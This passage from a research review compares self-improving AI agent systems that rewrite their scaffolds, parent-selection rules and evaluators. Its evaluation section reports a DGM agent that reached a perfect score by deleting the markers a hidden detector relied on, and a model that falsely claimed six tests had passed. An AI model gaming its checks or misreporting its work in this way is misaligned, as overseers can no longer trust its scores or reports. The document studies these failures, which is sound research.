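Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues read the crossover as a sign of the ceiling that frozen weights impose. But on LiveMath, the same medium improver and small solver scored 49.2% with OEO and 58.9% with SkillOpt, so the lower score reflects how well the improver organised its own search rather than the models' ceiling.

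### When one model does both jobs

*Multi-Task Self-Evolving Harnesses with the Agent as Its Own Optimizer* (Xu, 2026) had each model rewrite the scaffold it was running in. All the models started from the same 49 lines of code. In each of five rounds, the model attempted 60 tasks from five benchmarks, read the complete records of its attempts and edited the code. The new version replaced the old one if it ran and stayed within a limit on added lines.

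| Model | Average change on held-out tasks, in points |
|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | +5.3 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | +5.0 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | +1.9 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | −9.2 |

In both families the stronger model did better, and the small gain for GLM-5.3-Flash could be due to chance. Xu repeated the process three times with GPT-5.6 Sol and got nearly the same result each time, but ran it only once with each of the other models, so a single bad edit might explain much of Luna's loss.

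The design also made such a loss more likely, because the loop did not compare the new version's score with the old one's. A loop that did could have gone back to the original 49 lines. A different scaffold might still help Luna. *Task-CoEvolve* chose Luna for its main experiments because the model had room to improve.

With more structure, a fairly small model can improve its own scaffold. Tan and colleagues used Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, which has 35 billion weights but uses only about 3 billion at a time, for every job in their MetaRSI system. The system groups similar failures together. For each group, the model generates a possible cause, a change to a particular part of the scaffold and a prediction of the change's effect. The system keeps the combined changes only if they beat the best score so far. This raised the average score on four benchmarks by 6.6 points without changing the weights.

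Weaker models can gain a lot from a better scaffold even when they are poor at designing one themselves. *HarnessX* (2026) reports gains in 14 of 15 combinations of model and benchmark, with the weakest model gaining most. Its designers still expect small models to reach a "scaffolding ceiling", where they have the right tools and information but cannot reason well enough to use them.

### How SIA changes both scaffold and weights

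Training the model is one way past such a limit. *SIA* (Hebbar, Manawat and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that can both rewrite a scaffold and train the model inside it. Claude Sonnet 4.6 directs the process, and gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, solves the tasks.

1. Claude reads a description of the task and writes the first scaffold.
2. The gpt-oss-120b agent attempts the task. The system records its prompts, replies, tool calls and score.
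3. Claude reads the scaffold's code and these records, then decides whether to rewrite the scaffold or train the model.
4. If it chooses the scaffold, it writes an analysis and a new version of the code. The weights stay the same.
5. If it chooses training, it also picks a training method. The model produces many attempts, an automatic scorer grades them, and training makes high-scoring attempts more likely. The scaffold stays the same.
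6. The changed agent tries again, and the loop continues until the budget runs out.

The training uses LoRA, which adds a small set of trainable weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. In all three experiments, Claude rewrote the scaffold until progress stalled, then switched to training.

| Task | First agent | Scaffold changes only | Scaffold changes, then training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting criminal charges (LawBench) | 13.5% | 50.0% | 70.1% |
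| Speed score for a graphics-processor program | 0.105 | 0.120 | 1.475 |
| Score for cleaning up gene-activity data | 0.048 | 0.241 | 0.289 |

The scaffold changes hardly helped the graphics-processor program, while training cut its running time from 12,483 to 1,017 microseconds. On the other two tasks, the scaffold changes produced most of the total gain.

In Hebbar and colleagues' test on gene data, the improvement after training came from two lines of code that round the results to whole numbers and remove negative values. The scaffold search had missed those lines, but anyone could add them to a scaffold without changing the model's weights. The results therefore do not support their conclusion that training teaches the model things no scaffold can.

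More seriously, the 70.1% on LawBench is not a score on held-out tasks. During training, the model wrote scripts that ran on the test cases, and the scripts' scores served as the reward. The study also did not test training the weights without first improving the scaffold, or giving the stalled scaffold search as much extra computation as the weight training received.

### Scaffold alone, weights alone and both

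Tan and colleagues compared versions of MetaRSI that all used the same model, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, and had the same budget. They averaged five runs on four benchmarks of coding, science and maths.

| What the system could change | Average gain in points |
|---|---|
| Scaffold only | 6.6 |
| Weights only | 3.9 |
| Training data, weights and scaffold, in an order set by people | 7.3 |
| Training data, weights and scaffold, in an order the system chose | 10.9 |

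Changing the scaffold beat training the model on all four benchmarks. Doing both in a fixed order gained only 0.7 points over changing the scaffold alone, so most of the benefit of combining them depended on deciding when to do each. The training runs were modest, with a small model learning from examples it had helped to make, so a large training run or examples from a stronger model could change the ranking.

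Scaffold additions such as longer instructions and stored notes take up space in the model's input on every task, while training the model is a one-time expense. After training, MetaRSI tries deleting parts of the scaffold that the model may no longer need and restores them if accuracy falls.

Training cannot always replace a scaffold. *Understanding the Benefits of Scaffolds through Computational Separations* (2026) trained models on records of a scaffold's runs to test whether a model of the same size could learn to work without it. On bracket-matching problems and the puzzle game Sokoban, the trained models usually did worse than the original model with its scaffold, even with more data or longer training. On a set of arithmetic problems, however, a model trained to reason at greater length eventually did better than a scaffold that used a model with shorter reasoning to search for answers.

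### Is a better scaffold worth as much as a better model?

To compare the two, researchers need scores for both models in both scaffolds. *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget* (Darzi, Balija and He, 2026) reports such scores for GPT-4o (2024) and Claude Sonnet 4.5 (2025), averaged over twelve searches each. The table lists them alongside two of the transfer tests.

| Models and benchmark | Weaker model, old scaffold | Weaker model, new scaffold | Stronger model, old scaffold | Stronger model, new scaffold |
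|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, Polyglot | 22.0% | 28.4% | 57.4% | 65.2% |
| GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, HumanEval+ | 81.2% | 87.0% | 82.3% | 86.6% |
| Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, SWE-bench | 20.0% | 50.0% | 19.0% | 59.5% |
| Qwen and Gemini 3.1 Pro, *Co-Evolving Harnesses and Models* | 29.2% | 78.0% | 84.4% | 93.6% |

On Polyglot, replacing GPT-4o with Claude Sonnet 4.5 raised the score by 35 points, while rewriting GPT-4o's scaffold raised it by about six. But on HumanEval+, a set of short programming problems, GPT-4o with a new scaffold beat Claude with the old one. When a benchmark is easy for both models, the better model has little room to score higher.

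How much a newer model improves scores can also depend on the scaffold. When Zhang and colleagues ran Claude 3.7 Sonnet in DGM's basic first scaffold, it did no better than its predecessor, but in the final scaffold it led by 9.5 points.

Gains are smaller for current models that start with better scaffolds. In Tan and colleagues' experiment on Terminal-Bench 2.1, Gemini 3.1 Pro gained the most in one round of self-improvement, rising from 66.3% to 75.5%. This closed about half the gap to Claude Opus 5's starting score of 84.5%.

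### Measuring the gain in training compute

Percentage points are hard to compare across benchmarks. A measure called compute-equivalent gain instead expresses an improvement as the extra training computation that would have had the same effect. Suppose a developer trained a model with an amount of computation C, and changing its scaffold from Σ₀ to Σ₁ raises its score. Let C* be the amount of training that would give the same score with the old scaffold:

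score(C*, Σ₀) = score(C, Σ₁)

The compute-equivalent gain is C*/C. For example, suppose a score rises linearly with the logarithm of training computation, gaining 10 points for every tenfold increase. A scaffold that adds 5 points then has the same effect as multiplying training computation by √10, or about 3.2.

In *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023), Davidson, Denain and colleagues estimated how much more training computation would give the same improvement as techniques such as prompting, scaffolding and fine-tuning. Most techniques were equivalent to more than a fivefold increase, and some to more than a twentyfold one. These estimates come from models that are now old, and they don't cover self-rewriting systems.

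The 2026 studies in the table above report scores rather than compute-equivalent gains. Converting the scores would require a series of models that differ only in the amount of training, all tested in the same scaffold, but GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 also differ in their data, design and training methods. The choice of scaffold can also distort the result. For example, the scores of the two Claude models in DGM's first scaffold suggest that a better model would never have matched the new scaffold, which is clearly wrong.

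### What follows for forecasts

If better scaffolds can substitute for extra training, AI systems can improve between training runs, and a forecast based only on new models will miss some of the progress. The gains on current models support this, but it is harder to tell how long they will continue and whether they will carry over to the next model.

Tan and colleagues ran their six frontier models for three rounds on Terminal-Bench 2.1, with average gains of 7.3, 2.8 and 1.2 points. If the gains kept shrinking at about that rate, all later rounds together would add roughly one more point. But this is weak evidence of a general limit, because the average score had already reached 91.3% and few unsolved tasks remained. A forecaster would learn more from the same experiment on a much harder benchmark.

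A forecast also should not just add the gain from a new scaffold to the gain from the next model. Together, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and the new scaffold did better on SWE-bench than their separate gains would suggest, and slightly worse on HumanEval+. If new models learn to do what their scaffolds used to do for them, some of the earlier scaffold improvements will not improve the next generation's performance.

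Some scaffold gains also depend on progress in models. In SIA, a Claude model improved the scaffold of an older open model. A company that uses a newer model to write its scaffolds benefits from that model's training, even if the company does no training itself.

Forecasts of faster AI research should rest on evidence from research tasks, where the results are less encouraging. Elaborate scaffolds gave frontier models no measurable advantage on the machine-learning tasks that Brilliantov and colleagues used, which are much closer to AI research than bug fixing is. People designed those scaffolds, so an automated search might still find better ones.

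The contribution of a scaffold search over several years also depends on how often people have to repeat it. *DarwinX* proposes an experiment, needing few resources, that would replace the model, continue the search from the saved archive, and compare the number of generations needed with that of a search from scratch. If the archive saves most of the work, the search for each new model can build on the scaffolds developed for the last one. Otherwise, people have to start the search over with every model release.

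## Can the system take over the choice of which agent to modify next?

Self-rewriting systems need a rule for choosing which agent to modify next. In the Darwin Gödel Machine (DGM) and in the main experiments with hyperagents, people wrote this rule and the agents could not change it.

The choice matters because each new agent builds on the version it came from. DGM made little or no progress when it always modified its latest working agent. Zhang and colleagues tested a similar version of Hyperagents, in which each new agent replaced the last. The table gives median test scores from five runs, with 95% intervals in brackets.

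| Task | With an archive | Without an archive |
|---|---|---|
| Paper acceptance | 0.710 (0.590–0.750) | 0.0 (0.0–0.560) |
| Robot reward design | 0.372 (0.355–0.436) | 0.116 (0.0–0.348) |

Both differences are statistically significant. As with the fixed improver, the median of zero on the papers is probably due to the fault in the answer format. These results show that being able to return to earlier agents helps, but they don't show which agents to return to.

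### Letting hyperagents rewrite the rule

In a preliminary experiment, Zhang and colleagues made the selection rule part of the code that hyperagents can edit. The initial rule picked parents at random. In each iteration, the newest agent's version of the rule picked the next parent.

The researchers compared this with random selection throughout and with their usual hand-designed rule, which favours agents that score well and have few children. They ran each version five times and averaged the test scores on the paper and robot tasks.

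| Selection rule | Average test score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.428 | 0.407–0.432 |
| Editable, starting from random | 0.491 | 0.387–0.512 |
| Designed by hand | 0.532 | 0.384–0.586 |

None of the differences is statistically significant. But with only five runs of each rule, the test can find a significant difference only if one rule does better in all five paired comparisons, so it could easily miss a useful improvement.

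The first agent scored 0.030, so random selection from an archive seems to provide most of the gain, partly because the early gains were easy. An agent that guessed on the papers, in the right format, and used the simple height formula for the robot would average about 0.42, almost the same as the runs with random selection. A good selection rule may matter more beyond that level.

### The rules that hyperagents wrote

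In every run, the agents replaced random selection within a few iterations. They wrote versions of the upper confidence bound (UCB), a method from research on choosing between slot machines with unknown payouts. It adds a bonus to the score of each option that has had few tries:

UCB_i = x_i + c × √(ln(N + 1) / (n_i + 1))

Here x_i is agent i's rescaled score, n_i is its number of children, N is the total number of children in the archive, and c sets the size of the bonus.

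A small change in the constant c can change which agent the search modifies next. In the earlier example of four agents, A scores 0.5 and has four children, and B scores 0.4 and has none. If the rescaling gives the best agent 1 and the worst 0, setting c to 0.5 gives A 1.30 and B 1.34, so the rule picks B. Lowering c to 0.4 gives A 1.24 and B 1.20, so the rule picks A.

Later versions picked parents at random, weighted by score, and adjusted how strongly the weighting favoured the best agents. Some added bonuses for agents that were different from the others, recent, or in the top group.

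Several runs also included a check meant to detect when the search had stalled. In one version, if the variance of the scores fell below 0.01, the code multiplied c by 1.4. This check can misfire when scores are rising steadily. Scores of 0.60, 0.62, 0.64, 0.66 and 0.68, for example, have a variance of only 0.0008. If the larger c carries over each time, five misfires in a row make the bonus more than five times as large.

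Zhang and colleagues think the new rules performed worse than the hand-designed one because they were complicated and sensitive to their settings. The agents reliably wrote sensible components but did not consistently combine them into a strong rule.

The experiment's design may also have made good rules hard to find. The loop used the newest agent's rule regardless of that agent's score, and never measured how well the search went under each rule. UCB also appeared so early that it probably came from the model's training, with little evidence from the run that it would work there.

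### Judging an agent by its descendants

Meanwhile, researchers have kept redesigning this part by hand. The Huxley-Gödel Machine (HGM) addresses the problem that an agent with a high score may still be a poor starting point for further changes. Wang and colleagues pool the test results of an agent and all its descendants:

estimate = tasks passed by the agent and its descendants / tasks attempted by them

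Suppose agent P has the better score of two agents, but its descendants do badly.

| Agent | Its own tests | Its descendants' tests | Pooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 10 of 20 | 12 of 40 | 22 of 60 (37%) |
| Q | 8 of 20 | 24 of 40 | 32 of 60 (53%) |

A rule that looked only at the agents' own scores would favour P, while HGM favours Q. It does not always pick the agent with the higher estimate, because the estimate could be wrong. Instead it uses Thompson sampling, which draws a random number for each agent and picks the agent with the highest draw. The draws come from this distribution:

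Beta(τ(1 + passes), τ(1 + failures))

The more tests an agent and its descendants have had, the closer its draw tends to be to its pooled pass rate. τ is the total budget divided by the remaining budget, so it grows from 1 during the run and makes the draws less random towards the end. In this example, P would draw a higher number than Q about one time in 30 at the start of the run, and about one time in 200 once half the budget was used.

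HGM also separates testing from modification. DGM tests each new agent on a batch of tasks as soon as it is created, even if the agent fails the first nine. HGM runs one task at a time and can switch to a more promising agent after each result. It creates a new agent only when the number of task attempts, raised to the power 0.6, is at least the number of agents. This allows about 55 agents after 800 attempts.

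Wang and colleagues prove that a search that knew the true value of each agent's line of descendants could make the same decisions as Schmidhuber's Gödel machine. The proof assumes that searching for proofs uses no resources, tests are repeatable, and only the final agent's score matters. HGM has only a rough estimate of that value. The true value depends on the best descendant, whereas the estimate is an average of test results. To bring the two closer, HGM gives more tests to agents that are already doing well, so they count for more in the average.

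### How much do better predictions help?

To check the estimate, Wang and colleagues used finished runs to compare each system's rating of an agent with the best score reached by any of that agent's descendants. For HGM, they left out the branch containing the best descendant so that the estimate would not include the result it was supposed to predict. The table gives the correlations, first with more weight on agents that had more tests and then with equal weights.

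| System | SWE-bench, weighted | SWE-bench, equal | Polyglot, weighted | Polyglot, equal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DGM | 0.285 | 0.406 | 0.383 | 0.357 |
| SICA | 0.444 | 0.444 | 0.274 | 0.274 |
| HGM | 0.778 | 0.512 | 0.626 | 0.873 |

HGM's estimate was the best predictor in all four columns, although its lead on SWE-bench was small with equal weights. The comparison somewhat favours HGM, because its estimate uses results from descendants that do not yet exist when the loop first decides whether to modify an agent. Each system's correlations also come from its own run, with different agents.

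Better predictions led to only slightly better agents. With 800 task attempts per method, HGM's final agent solved two more tasks than DGM's on a 60-task SWE-bench subset and scored 30.5% to DGM's 27.1% on Polyglot. HGM's lead was also small in Ren and colleagues' runs on SWE-bench Pro.

HGM's clearer advantage was in processor time. It used 347 hours on Polyglot, compared with 2,385 for DGM. But Wang and colleagues expected the saving to come mainly from running modifications and tests in parallel, so the saving is weak evidence for judging agents by their descendants.

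Other researchers have adopted the rule anyway. The University of Cambridge's *who evaluates the evaluator* (2026) describes a system that uses the rule to choose which agent to test, then gives that agent the role and task on which it has been measured the fewest times.

### Comparing agents before testing them

A new agent has no descendants, and testing it takes time. *Self Improvement via Fast Tree-search* presents SIFT, a system that uses a language model to get a quicker estimate of the agent's quality. The model compares the new agent's code with that of an existing agent and judges which is better. SIFT repeats this comparison for up to ten of the strongest agents in the archive, without showing the model the benchmark tasks.

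SIFT combines these judgements with the Bradley-Terry model, a standard way to turn wins and losses into a ranking. Each agent i has a strength θ_i, and the chance that the judge prefers i to j is

θ_i / (θ_i + θ_j)

An agent with strength 3 should therefore beat one with strength 1 three times out of four. SIFT finds the strengths that best fit all the results so far, then uses the ranking to choose parents:

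chance of picking i ∝ exp(−α × judge rank − β × accuracy rank) / (1 + v_i)^η

Rank 1 is the best, and v_i is the number of times the loop has already picked agent i. People set α, β and η. With η = 1, the last factor has the same form as DGM's, except that SIFT also counts picks that led to broken children.

Until an agent's test results arrive, the loop uses the parent agent's accuracy instead, so it can modify the new agent without waiting. Ten comparisons cost about 44 cents, and testing one agent on 50 Polyglot tasks cost about $6.

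With o3-mini solving the tasks, SIFT's best agent scored 35.1% on the full Polyglot benchmark after 30 modifications, while DGM's reached 30.7% after 80. Three more SIFT runs scored between 32.0% and 35.6%, so its lead probably isn't just luck. But the lead can't all be credited to the selection rule, because SIFT used a different model to write the changes (DGM's had been withdrawn) and a newer model as the judge. When SIFT used the same Qwen models as HGM, it scored 31.1% to HGM's 30.5%.

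### Scoring an edit before it runs

SIFT still has to create an agent before the judge can rate it. Darzi and colleagues go a step earlier and score proposed edits before the loop adopts any of them. For each edit, they use the parent's success rate and eight numbers that summarise the text of the change. A linear formula combines them:

predicted score = w · X + b

X holds the nine inputs, and w and b are constants. To set the constants, each run first tries 96 edits and measures how well the resulting agents do. The constants then stay fixed for 24 steps. In each step, the model proposes eight edits and the loop tests only the one with the highest prediction.

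Until an agent or one of its descendants has test results, HGM makes the agent's random draw from the same distribution, whatever the edit changed. The linear formula can distinguish between edits before any tests, though not very well. Within the 96 edits, the rank correlation between predicted and measured scores was only 0.18 to 0.34.

Darzi and colleagues compared their formula with HGM's rule for choosing parents, using twelve runs of each and the same number of task attempts. The scores are on held-out tasks.

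| Model and benchmark | HGM's rule | Parent's success rate only | Full formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, HumanEval+ | 85.1% | 84.2% | 87.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, HumanEval+ | 86.5% | 85.3% | 86.6% |
| GPT-4o, Polyglot | 25.7% | 23.0% | 28.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, Polyglot | 64.0% | 60.4% | 65.2% |

The full formula had the highest average each time, but its lead over HGM's rule was small. For GPT-4o on HumanEval+, it led by 1.9 points, with a 95% interval from −0.9 to 4.7. Its lead over the version that ignored the text of the edit was clearer in that setting, at 2.8 points with an interval from 0.7 to 5.0. The text of an edit therefore seems to contain some information about whether the edit will help.

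It is perhaps more surprising that the formula kept up with HGM's rule at all, since measuring the first 96 edits took about two thirds of its budget on Polyglot and nearly three quarters on HumanEval+. HGM's rule didn't need these measurements, so it could try 144 or 176 new agents during the main search, compared with 24 for the formula. This suggests that many of the agents HGM's rule created added little.

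### When the evidence matters more than the choice

The Mendel Gödel Machine keeps HGM's rule for choosing a parent but gives the parent more evidence from comparisons across tasks and branches. Liu and colleagues gave both systems the same model, the same starting agent, 200 task attempts and 24 modifications.

| System | SWE-bench subset | Polyglot subset |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 68.3% | 50.8% |
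| HGM | 73.3% | 77.9% |
| Mendel Gödel Machine | 78.3% | 93.2% |

The 15-point lead on Polyglot is much larger than the differences between selection rules above. The lead on SWE-bench is only three tasks, but it persisted when Liu and colleagues moved the two scaffolds to other models. The Mendel scaffold scored 66.7% to HGM's 60.0% with DeepSeek-V4-Flash, and 75.0% to 70.0% with DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

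Liu and colleagues explain the advantage with a simple model of diagnosis. If a failed task depends on five features of the scaffold, and any of them could be at fault, an editor that picks one at random has at least a one in five chance of finding a faulty one. If a second failed task has the same cause but shares only two of those features, the editor can choose between those two, and its chance rises to at least one in two. The argument depends on the two failures having a common cause. In simulations where comparing attempts made edits no more accurate, the system did about as well as HGM.

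Removing comparisons across tasks alone lowered the Polyglot score to 79.7%, and removing comparisons across branches alone lowered it to 74.6%. Both scores are close to HGM's 77.9%, so each kind of comparison seems to have added little without the other. The two might work well together, or the full system might have scored high by chance. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the cost of the experiments limited how many times they could repeat them.

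The new edits also affect the choice of agent. When the loop compares agents from different branches on a task that one solved and the other failed, it modifies the one that failed, even if the selection rule had picked the other.

### Systems that rewrite their search rules

*EvoX* (Liu, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) gives a model much more help in designing a search rule than the hyperagents had. The system searches for better programs and other solutions rather than better agents. Its search rule determines which earlier solution to modify, which others to show the model as examples, and whether to ask for a small refinement or a new structure.

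1. The search starts with a rule that picks earlier solutions at random, and uses it for a fixed number of attempts, W.
2. The system measures how much the best score rose, from s_start to s_end.
3. It gives the rule a score of J = (s_end − s_start) × log(1 + s_start) / √W.
4. If the rise is below a threshold, a model writes a new rule. It sees earlier rules with their scores, and a summary of the current solutions.
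5. If the new rule passes a validity check, the search continues with it and keeps all the solutions found so far.

The logarithm gives more credit for gains that start from higher scores. A gain of 0.05 from 0.8 counts for about 45% more than the same gain from 0.5. A rule that raises the best score from zero gets no credit, however large the gain, because log(1) = 0. People designed the formula for scoring the search rules that the model designs.

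EvoX beat three systems with mostly fixed search rules on 96% of its maths and computer-systems tasks. On 172 competitive programming problems, its median score was 75.5, compared with 56.2 for the best of the others. Each system had 100 iterations. This is good evidence that a model can write useful search rules when the system tracks how well each one works. But testing an agent usually takes much more compute than testing a solution, so a search for better agents might not be able to try enough rules.

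*Harnessing Agentic Evolution* (Zhang, Gu and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar idea to agents. In its system, AEvo, a separate meta-agent edits the search procedure, lets the search run for several rounds, and then edits the procedure again. The first procedure always modifies the best agent so far, but the meta-agent can change that rule, along with how the search writes new agents and uses feedback.

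| System | Terminal-Bench | ARC-AGI-2 |
|---|---|---|
| ADAS | 38.6% | 36.0% |
| DGM | 44.3% | 29.8% |
| AEvo | 53.8% | 47.0% |

These figures are averages of three runs of 20 rounds each, with Gemini 3 Flash running the agents. AEvo's lead is large, but it cost about three times as much per round as the other systems, and the researchers did not compare them at equal cost.

The selection rule may also have had little to do with AEvo's lead. In the one ARC-AGI-2 search the paper follows in detail, the meta-agent made the search try several answers and score them, fixed a fault in how the search read the puzzles, and allowed more rounds of refinement. When progress stalled, the meta-agent dropped old feedback and asked for more varied attempts. Most of these edits changed how agents worked on a puzzle, not the rule for choosing which agent to modify next. The last two edits made the results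 worse.

*Bilevel Autoresearch* (2026) puts one research loop around another. The inner loop searches for better settings for training a neural network. The outer loop reads the inner loop's code, looks for bottlenecks and adds new search methods during the run. Both loops use the same model, so a stronger model cannot explain any improvement, but the outer loop uses extra computation.

| System | What it can rewrite | What stays fixed |
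|---|---|---|
| Hyperagents with editable selection | the agent and the rule for choosing parents | scoring, tasks, model, number of iterations, use of the newest agent's rule |
| EvoX | solutions and the rule for choosing and varying them | scoring, budget, W, stall threshold, formula for J, validity check |
| AEvo | agents and the search procedure | scoring, record of results, the meta-agent's own instructions |
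| *Bilevel Autoresearch* | training settings and the inner loop's search code | the outer loop |

In the last three systems, the part that rewrites the search rules cannot rewrite itself. *Bilevel Autoresearch* suggests applying the method to the outer loop too, as future work. Hyperagents avoid this limit because the agent that writes the selection rule can also edit itself, but their rules only came close to the one people designed.

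## Can the system take over its own evaluation?

When hyperagents write a poor rule for choosing parents, they waste iterations, but the scores still show that the agents have stopped improving. A poor scoring rule is harder to notice because the loop uses it to decide what counts as an improvement. An agent that could edit the scoring rule could raise its score by making the test easier. In *Hyperagents*, Zhang and colleagues write that a fully self-referential system should in principle be able to change its evaluation too, but they kept the tasks and scoring fixed.

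### A perfect score without a fix

Hiding the scoring code from the agent is not enough to prevent gaming. When its input was very long, Claude 3.5 Sonnet sometimes wrote text that looked like a tool call and its result without calling any tool. In one case, it reported that six tests had passed when it had not run them. Zhang and colleagues ran the Darwin Gödel Machine (DGM) for 150 iterations to see whether it could fix this fault.

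Each agent got a score from 0 to 2, averaged over three SWE-bench tasks. An agent earned up to one point for having no faked tool use in its log, and only then could earn up to one more for using real tools in every call to the model. The agent's code added special markers to the log whenever a tool really ran. A hidden function checked the model's own text for these markers, which would mean the model had imitated a tool call.

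One agent reached the perfect score of 2.0 after two modifications by removing the markers the detector relied on, despite an instruction not to change them. The model could still fake tool use. The runner-up scored 1.67 without cheating and had partly fixed the fault. The changes that led to it included better logging and attempts to delete faked tool use from the model's output.

A loop that returned its top-scoring agent would have returned the wrong one. The agent could not edit the detector, but it could edit the log that the detector read, so a secure evaluator needs protected inputs as well as protected code. Hiding the detector helped, because agents gamed it more often when they could see it. This was one run with an old model, so it does not show how often current systems would do the same.

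A scoring rule can also fail when nobody tampers with it. Chen and colleagues describe a robotics system that accepted a change only after it passed replays, trials in new scenes and a held-out task. The system never completed the target task in 123 rounds. The code that checked whether the robot had reached its target used a spherical boundary, and the agent learned to stop exactly on the sphere's surface.

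### A final test with the same bias

A final test on new tasks guards against mistaking lucky selection for real improvement, but it can still mislead if its grader makes the same mistakes as the judge that guided the search. This matters most for work such as papers and essays, where the grader is often another language model. Chen and colleagues examined 90 studies of recursive self-improvement, 34 of which guided the search at least partly with a model's judgement.

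They split the search judge's error on an agent c into random noise and a bias b(c), such as a preference for long or plausible answers. The final grader's error is λ b(c) plus noise of its own. λ (lambda) measures how much of the bias the two graders share. It is 0 if the final grader's errors are unrelated to the bias and 1 if the same judge does both jobs in the same way. If the final grader's own noise averages out to zero, then on average

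measured gain − true gain = λ × [b(final agent) − b(first agent)]

In a self-play experiment that the paper cites, a model's own judge passed 72% of its answers at the start and 94% at the end, while the share of correct answers stayed at 20%. The judge's initial 52-point overestimate cancels out when we subtract the starting score from the final one, so only the 22-point growth in the bias affects the measured gain. A final grader that shared half of the bias would show an 11-point gain where there was none.

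A judge from a different company may not solve the problem. In the same experiment, judges from other model families accepted many of the wrong answers, and so did a strict panel of three judges.

The error can also build up during a run. If every accepted change adds at least δ to the bias, the final test overstates the true gain by at least λδ times the expected number of accepted changes. With λ = 0.5, δ = 2 points and ten accepted changes, the overstatement is at least 10 points.

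To estimate λ, researchers need a reference whose errors are unrelated to the judge's bias, such as tests that run the code or grades from experts. MASS, one of the systems with a swap test, used one model as agent, evaluator and optimiser. Its scores from model judges rose, while its results on two benchmarks with executable tests stayed flat. The benchmarks may have measured different skills, but the gap is a reason to doubt the judges' scores.

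### Scores from a changing judge

If the system replaces its judge during a run, scores from different rounds are no longer comparable. Suppose one reviewer accepts 20% of an agent's papers and a more lenient replacement accepts 40% of the same papers. The score doubles although the agent has not changed. A stricter replacement could hide progress.

Testing every new judge on the same labelled examples shows whether the judges are getting better. As Chen and colleagues point out, it does not make the agents' scores from different judges comparable. Comparable scores would require one judge to grade the old and new work together.

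### Improving without task scores

The coding systems ELITE and SelfSearch don't use benchmark scores during their searches, so they cannot game them. When ELITE's model combines its seven modified versions, it checks for changes that overlap, conflict, are incomplete, or are needlessly complex. In one round, it combined a version that reported whether a command had failed with another that could read very long output without timing out, and the result did both.

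People still wrote the automatic checks, which test whether the code compiles, loads and keeps the required interfaces, and whether the change modifies only permitted files. The combined version must also pass short tests of its tool calls and main steps. Ren and colleagues tried removing the checks in one comparison. In another, they kept the checks but, instead of combining versions, chose the one that solved the most of 30 SWE-bench Pro tasks.

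| Version | SWE-bench Pro | SWE-bench Verified | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|---|
| First agent | 60.0% | 64.0% | 64.0% |
| ELITE | 85.6% | 73.3% | 69.3% |
| ELITE without the checks | 59.4% | 51.3% | 45.3% |
| Best of seven by task score | 91.7% | 70.0% | 62.0% |

Without the checks, ten rounds of self-improvement left the agent worse than it started. So although ELITE doesn't use task scores, it still depends on tests. It keeps only one line of agents, so one broken version can spoil all the later ones. In the run that Ren and colleagues examined most closely, the final check rejected two of seven combined versions. The earlier check on individual changes rejected seven of 48, but six of those rejections were mistakes, so the final check was probably more useful.

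Choosing by task score gave a better result on SWE-bench Pro and worse results on the other two benchmarks. This fits the idea that selecting by score favors improvements on the tasks being measured. But the results come from a single run and differ by fewer than four tasks on each benchmark.

Without scores, however, ELITE cannot detect when it has made the agent worse. In the same closely examined run, the SWE-bench Pro score rose from 60.0% to 86.7% over five accepted versions, but fell twice along the way. The researchers learned this only by testing the versions afterwards.

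ELITE's instructions also contain people's views about good design. They ask for a few changes that support one another, discourage repeated full attempts at a task, and forbid edits to tests or the use of benchmark-specific information. The approach may suit coding agents especially well, because a model can often tell from a program's code that a tool will time out, but would find it harder to tell whether an agent will judge research papers well.

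### Evaluators that evolve with the agents

Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues (2026), in *The Red Queen Gödel Machine*, describe a system that keeps scores but can improve the evaluator that gives them. Its name comes from a hypothesis in biology that each species has to adapt because its competitors keep evolving. The Red Queen Gödel Machine (RQGM) works in phases:

1. Each program in the archive contains agents that do the tasks, evaluators that grade their work, and a meta-agent that can edit both.
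2. During a phase, one evaluator stays fixed and grades all the agents' work. Meanwhile, new evaluators compete on a separate set of examples with fixed labels.
3. At the end of the phase, a new evaluator takes over only if it beats the current one on a cautious estimate of accuracy.
4. The system then deletes every score that depended on the old evaluator. It regrades an agent's saved work when the search needs it.

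The deletion prevents the search from comparing scores given by different evaluators. The cautious estimate is the 5th percentile of the distribution

Beta(1 + correct, 1 + wrong)

An evaluator that gets 8 of 10 examples right receives a score of about 0.53, and one that gets 80 of 100 right receives about 0.73, so an evaluator is unlikely to be selected because of a few lucky answers. Iacob and colleagues also prove that if the system picks the evaluator with the highest estimate, and every estimate is within η of the true accuracy on the labelled set, the replacement can be at most 2η less accurate than the old evaluator. If the estimates are off by up to 3 points, for example, the replacement can be at most 6 points less accurate.

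The guarantee covers only the labelled examples. An evaluator could do well on them and still misjudge the agents' new work, which may look quite different.

| Task | Evaluator that can change | Fixed reference |
|---|---|---|
| Coding | code reviewer | the benchmark's tests, and code changes labelled accepted or rejected |
| Writing papers | paper reviewer | conferences' decisions on submitted papers |
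| Writing proofs | proof grader | experts' grades for Olympiad-level solutions |

The main baseline combines hyperagents with the search method of the Huxley-Gödel Machine and keeps its evaluators fixed. On DeepSWE, a benchmark of long software tasks, RQGM's agent solved 82.1% of the held-out tasks and the baseline's solved 75.0%, both with GPT-6 Astra. On Polyglot, the scores were 71.7% and 69.9%. The benchmarks' own tests gave the final scores, so shared bias is not a concern here. But the DeepSWE percentages are consistent with a test set of only 28 tasks, in which case the lead would be two tasks. The comparison also doesn't separate the benefit of adding a code reviewer from the benefit of letting that reviewer evolve.

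### Papers and proofs

Paper writing is a harder test of the idea, because no benchmark can score a new paper directly. Iacob and colleagues had four automatic reviewers judge each writing agent's papers. One of the four was RQGM's own reviewer, so the last column of the table excludes it.

| Writing agent | Tokens used in the search | Accepted, four reviewers | Accepted, without RQGM's reviewer |
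|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 42.5 million | 21.8% | 25.7% |
| RQGM at a similar cost | 44.6 million | 38.8% | 42.0% |
| Best found by RQGM | 221.8 million | 40.5% | 43.7% |

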